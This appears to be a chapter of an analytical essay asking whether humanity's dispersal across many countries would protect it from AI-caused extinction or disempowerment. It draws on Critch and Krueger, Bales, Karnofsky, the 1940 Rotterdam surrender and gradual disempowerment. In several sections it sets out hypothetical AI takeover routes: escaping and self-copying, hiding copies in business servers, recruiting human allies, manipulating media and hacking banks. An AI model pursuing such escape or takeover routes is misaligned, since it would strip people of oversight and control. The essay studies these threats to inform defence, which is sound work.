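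Humanity's long survival is only limited evidence that it is safe from extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note that nature has not caused human extinction in the past 100 centuries. By Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, the risk for the next century is 1 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 1 percent. They treat this as an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. This limit doesn't apply to human technology, which they consider much more dangerous, or to an attacker that chooses its methods because they reach everyone.

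#### No continuing pursuit

A disaster ends, but a total attacker can return for the survivors, as hunters did on the islands they cleared. A group of 5,000 people growing by 3 percent a year gains about 150 people in the first year. If the attacker killed 200 of them each year, the group would disappear in less than 50 years.

The Aboriginal Tasmanians show how quickly isolation can stop protecting people. They had survived alone for about 10,000 years, but violence and disease killed most of them within about 30 years of British settlement in 1803. Their descendants still live in Tasmania.

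An AI could keep up such a pursuit only if it could keep itself running, as RAND's fourth requirement implies. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in its reply to RAND that an AI in control of the world could take as long as it liked. It could therefore keep human workers until machines could replace them. This is a serious gap in the case for dispersal, because hiding places that protect people for a year might not protect them for a century. But the AI would still need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it.

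#### A habitable planet

Critch and Krueger suggest that an AI might not need any such reason. They define a "prepotent" AI as one whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop or reverse even if they all agreed to try. It wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people in every way. They compare it to a virus that kills a much larger organism by using its body to make copies of itself.

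People need a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, breathable air, clean water and complex food. Machines can already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. If an AI kept changing the Earth for its own purposes, it might eventually break one of the conditions people need without aiming to harm anyone. Each change may be unlikely to do so, but there are many possible changes. If the AI made 20 independent changes, each with a 2 percent chance of making the planet uninhabitable, the chance that at least one would do so is about 33 percent.

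This directly challenges RAND's first requirement, that an AI must aim at extinction. Dispersal would give little protection, because the harmful change would affect islands as well as cities. People can survive in hostile places with machines, but a few thousand survivors would struggle to build and maintain them.

The argument depends on a large assumption, though, because Critch and Krueger define prepotent AI as unstoppable. They are therefore describing what could happen after people have lost the ability to intervene. They also compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would probably be uninhabitable. That comparison may exaggerate the danger, because developers don't choose AI systems at random and generally want people to survive. Critch and Krueger accept that enough care and coordination might keep the Earth within the necessary limits, but they don't estimate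 how much it would take.

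## Whether dispersal protects humanity's ability to resist

A few thousand people on a remote island might keep the species alive after a catastrophe, but they couldn't switch off a data center on another continent. An AI trying to take control of the world could ignore them, as long as it stopped the people who could interfere.

To interfere, people have to notice what is happening, agree that it needs a response, organize one, and act in a way that matters to the attacker. An attacker can win by blocking any of these steps, even if everyone stays alive and free. Suppose the restaurant that pays the courier firm's riders late wants to keep doing so. It can falsify its accounts so that none of the nine riders notices, pay two of them to argue against a boycott, or jam their phones. If they boycott it anyway, it can hire the student with the bicycle and lose little from the boycott.

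### Power to act and power over others

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do many different things, such as grow food or build a factory. Power-over is the ability to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and her patients can do more too.

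This matters because the usual reason for expecting an AI to seek power is that money, energy and equipment help with almost any goal. That is a reason to seek power-to, and it doesn't directly follow that people would lose their own power. Bales sees two ways they might. An AI could seek power over people to use their labor or stop them from shutting it down, or it could take so many resources that people had too few left.

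Bales calls one possible result "disenfranchisement", in which humans no longer influence the course of civilization. People could be disenfranchised and still live well. In his most extreme example, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs its own affairs, while AIs control the rest of the galaxy.

Bales also argues that an AI might not try to rule people by force. A weak AI couldn't do it, and a very strong one might have no use for human labor and nothing to fear from human anger. Between the two is a possible "Goldilocks zone" where controlling people is both feasible and worthwhile, but Bales isn't sure it exists. Even there, trade might be a better option than war, because people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment rests on speculative claims and that the matter is unsettled.

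Strategic paralysis takes away an opponent's ability to act (its "power-to") without giving the attacker power over anyone. Bombing a telephone exchange may stop a government from giving orders, but it doesn't make anyone obey the bomber. Paralysis could be enough for an AI that only needed people out of its way, but one that needed human workers would also have to make them cooperate.

### Rotterdam in May 1940

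In its reply to RAND's study of extinction, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but kill enough people to convince the rest that resistance is pointless. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam. The Observatory said the bombing killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population.

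The death toll is too high. Stadsarchief Rotterdam's *Jaaroverzicht 2022* (2022), an annual report by the city's archives, lists 1,150 names, which include all civilian and military war dead from 10 to 14 May. NIOD's *German and Allied bombing raids on the Netherlands (in numbers)*, from the Dutch institute for war studies, puts civilian deaths in the 14 May raid at 650 to 900. The correction slightly strengthens the Observatory's point, since the Dutch surrendered after losing even fewer people in the raid.

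But the Dutch were already losing the war. By that morning German tanks had reached the south bank of the river in Rotterdam, French troops were withdrawing from the south of the country, and the Dutch army had abandoned its main eastern defense line overnight. Still, General Henri Winkelman, the commander-in-chief, at first meant to keep fighting after Rotterdam fell. He changed his mind when the Germans threatened to destroy Utrecht as well.

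Winkelman could surrender because the cabinet had given him the authority before it left for London the previous evening. About three and a half hours after the bombs fell, he ordered his units by telex to surrender. Some had hardly fought and didn't want to stop. The admiral at Den Helder, who had a garrison of 10,000, planned to hold out, but Winkelman talked him out of it. The Germans didn't have to defeat each unit separately because one commander could order all the Dutch units to stop.

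The surrender had limits. According to Joods Monument's *Bombardment of Rotterdam*, the government in London excluded the province of Zeeland, where troops held out for a few more days with French help. Many Dutch warships escaped to England, and the Germans did not control the Dutch colonies. The exiled government could also still change course, and in September 1940 Queen Wilhelmina replaced her prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer, who had wanted to negotiate with Germany.

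Inside the country, the Germans could govern with a fairly small staff because most Dutch civil servants stayed in their jobs. The Germans used Dutch population records to help find Jews, and murdered about three-quarters of the Jews living in the Netherlands. Resistance grew as the occupation became harsher. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the population register in The Hague, whose records the Germans used to detect forged identity papers. That September the Dutch government in London called a railway strike by radio, and about 30,000 workers walked out. The Germans retaliated by blocking food shipments, which contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people.

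Rotterdam therefore supports both sides. A small loss of life, a credible threat and a hopeless military position were enough to end the Netherlands' organized defense in an afternoon, but Dutch resistance continued until the country's liberation five years later.

Humanity would be harder to force into surrender than the Dutch were, because nobody can order every army in the world to stop fighting, as Winkelman could order the Dutch forces to. But it would also be harder for humanity to recover from defeat. The Dutch had London to retreat to and Allied armies to liberate them, whereas no outside power would come to help if an AI defeated every country.

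A threat like the one against Utrecht also works only if people believe that surrendering will save them. If people expected an AI to kill them anyway, they would have little reason to surrender, and the AI might face the kind of desperate popular resistance that Warden described.

### The case that humanity is hard to disable

The world has nearly 200 governments, most of them with their own armed forces, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. An attacker that captured one president would gain nothing in the country next door. As the Spaniards found with the Apaches, a peace with one group doesn't bind the others. People speak thousands of languages, and hundreds of millions of farms grow food under very different conditions, so a method that worked in one place might fail in another.

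Governments can also respond in parallel without a common plan. In the spring of 2020, most of the world's governments closed schools within a few weeks of one another because of COVID-19. No treaty required them to, but they could all see the danger and copy one another, much as protesters without a leader can converge on a well-known square.

How much protection this gives depends on whether one successful group is enough. Suppose 20 countries could each resist an attacker, and each has a 10 percent chance of noticing in time and responding effectively:

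| What it takes to stop the attacker | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|
| Any one country | 88 percent |
| At least five countries | 4 percent |

If any one of the 20 countries can stop the attacker, the attacker has to block all of them. If five have to succeed, it can let four through. Dispersal is therefore a strong defense when any group can stop the attacker alone, perhaps by shutting down the only site it runs on, but a weak one when several groups have to act together.

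These figures assume that the countries succeed or fail independently. If all of them rely on one communications system, and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of disabling it and making every response fail, the 88 percent falls to 44.

### The case that it isn't

That shared communications system has real counterparts. Three American companies sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, and banks around the world use a common messaging service for international payments. Neighboring countries often share a power grid. Cities depend on food that arrives by truck, and those deliveries depend on computers to place the orders and banks to settle them. The CrowdStrike failure and the Iberian blackout both showed that many separately managed units can stop working at the same time. Governments with independent chains of command may be less independent in practice if their offices use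 the same software.

Governments are slow to agree when they can't each act on their own. Member states of the World Health Organization decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. They adopted it in May 2025 but left one of the hardest parts, how to share dangerous germs and the benefits of studying them, for later talks. An AI could exploit such delays. It could also make the danger ambiguous, so that governments had no obvious signal to respond to.

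People can also help the attacker. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that an AI might manipulate what people believe through the media, or hack banks for money to hire people to do what it needed. Differences between countries give the attacker potential allies as well as obstacles. The Tlaxcaltecs helped the Spanish fight the Aztecs for their own reasons, and a government losing a war might accept an AI's help. Language would be a smaller obstacle than it was for past invaders, because AI systems can translate.

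The most serious weakness of dispersal as a protection is that the ability to resist effectively is much more concentrated than the population. A village can feed itself and make its own decisions without being able to affect a distant data center. The people and institutions that could do so include data center and power grid operators, the few companies that make advanced chips, and the governments that can give them orders or attack their facilities. An AI would need to deceive, pay or disable enough of them, and it could leave most of humanity alone.

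### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity even if no single system were much more intelligent than a person. The essay covers whether AIs would win such a conflict, but not why they would start one.

The argument depends on training an AI taking far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 percent of the number of working-age people. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and make further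 copies.

Karnofsky considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so each side's systems would balance the others'. He replied that a balance between countries would not help if the AIs in all of them sided with one another against people. The outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with humanity's.

He accepted that people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most servers. AIs planning a takeover would therefore need a safe place to operate before anyone realized what they were doing. They might persuade human allies to rent property for them, or use a company's servers while appearing to do its work. He thought keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't remove the danger, because one that escaped could hack or rent enough computers to copy itself.

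The estimate of 300 million depends on guesses about future hardware, but the argument would hold even if the number were 30 million, since that many skilled workers with a common aim would still be formidable. The argument depends more on the assumption that the AIs would cooperate with each other. Bales thinks people might be able to ally with some AI systems against others, but if Karnofsky is right, the systems that people turned to for help might be on the other side.

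Separate programs can sometimes coordinate without anyone telling them to. In simulations, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high together without exchanging messages. Keeping prices high is very different from jointly attacking humanity, so these simulations provide little evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would take part in such an attack.

### Attention, staff and patience

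Many targets in earlier sections survived because the attacker ran out of resources or will. Police couldn't watch every member of a cannabis network, the search parties on Lubang went home, and governments stopped paying for malaria control when only a few cases remained. People are often safe for a similar reason, because nobody thinks finding them is worth the effort.

AI could make it much easier to monitor large numbers of people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 people. The 300 million AI copies Karnofsky describes would amount to one for every 27 people in the world. They could work at night and read messages in any common language, they wouldn't retire, and voters couldn't order them to stop.

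Surveillance alone doesn't give an attacker control over people. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protests of 1989, but the East German government fell anyway, because it lost Soviet backing and its leaders were unwilling to use enough force. To act on what it learned, an AI would also need robots, weapons it could operate remotely, or people willing to follow its orders, because copies on a server can't arrest anyone or drive a truck.

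Human staff can also refuse to cooperate, as Dutch railway workers did in 1944 and as soldiers have often done when ordered to fire on a crowd. An AI that could replace its human helpers with machines would remove this limit. Until then, it would have to keep many people deceived, frightened or well paid.

### What the attacker depends on

An AI with hundreds of millions of copies might have no leader to kill, but its supplies would be centralized. It needs electricity, cooling, chips and repairs, and people currently provide nearly all of them. Large data centers and the substations that feed them are good targets by the standard in Warden's rings, because there are fairly few of them and they take a long time to replace. Identical copies might also share a flaw that would let one method disable millions of them at once.

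People could use this weakness only if they knew where to strike. Disconnecting a known data center is simple if its operators cooperate. If copies of the AI were hidden among ordinary business software in hundreds of places, people might have to shut down far more, including systems that control their own water, payments and food deliveries. The outcome would then depend on whether people could endure the shutdown longer than the AI could.

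Suppose the data centers have five days of fuel for their backup generators and a city has three days of food. The city will need the power back before the generators run out of fuel. If it has ten days of food, it can wait until they do.

Local fallback therefore helps people resist as well as survive. A town that can pump water, buy food with cash and run its clinic without outside networks can manage without them, so its government can credibly threaten to turn them off. Some preparations also help people organize, as leaflets did for Sudan's resistance committees.

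A fallback has to work without the systems it replaces. A backup radio is little use if its operator needs an online directory to find the right frequency. A fallback also needs people who know how to use it, and staff who have relied on automatic controls for ten years may have forgotten how to run a water plant by hand.

Local fallback would lose much of its value against an AI with its own power stations and repair robots, because cutting off the shared grid would then mainly hurt people.

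### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can withhold their cooperation. Voting and consumer choice also matter, but they may depend on this need more than people realize, since companies and governments have always needed people.

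If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people's work, and a strike no longer stops production. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and a police force of machines won't refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their people.

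Dispersal offers no protection against gradual disempowerment, and may make it worse. A company that insists on human managers could lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in its military decisions could fall behind its rivals. Many independent centers are also many competitors, each with the same reason to hand a little more control to AI. The Dutch knew on 10 May 1940 that Germany had invaded them, but gradual disempowerment might have no such day, and people might approve of each change when it happened.

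Repairing one area can also damage another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

Norway is a counterexample among oil states. It remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Citizens who secured their rights while governments still depended on them might similarly keep those rights once that dependence ends. The argument also requires AI to replace people in almost every role, including those where customers prefer a human. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim the outcome is certain, though they say nobody has a concrete plan for preventing it. They propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which would at least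 help people notice the change.

### Steps 5 and 6

Step 5 of the argument against paralysis is that humanity is a distributed network. This is true of command, since no government can surrender for the others. It is less true of connections and supplies, because people in many countries rely on the same cloud companies, payment systems and regional grids. It is least true of the means to stop a powerful AI, which are held by a few governments and companies.

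Step 6, that no attacker can paralyze humanity, doesn't follow. An attacker might disable something that everyone shares, or it might attack only the people who could have stopped it. A total attacker could then attack everyone else. People could also lose the ability to resist without any attacker, through a long series of commercial and political decisions.

Dispersal would probably preserve humanity's ability to resist an attacker that could strike only a few leaders and sites, provided that several groups could each do the attacker serious harm without the others' help and could manage without shared systems for longer than the attacker could. The second condition is easier to meet because today's AI systems need people to power and repair them. It is much less certain that enough groups would notice the threat in time, and dispersal alone doesn't ensure that they would.
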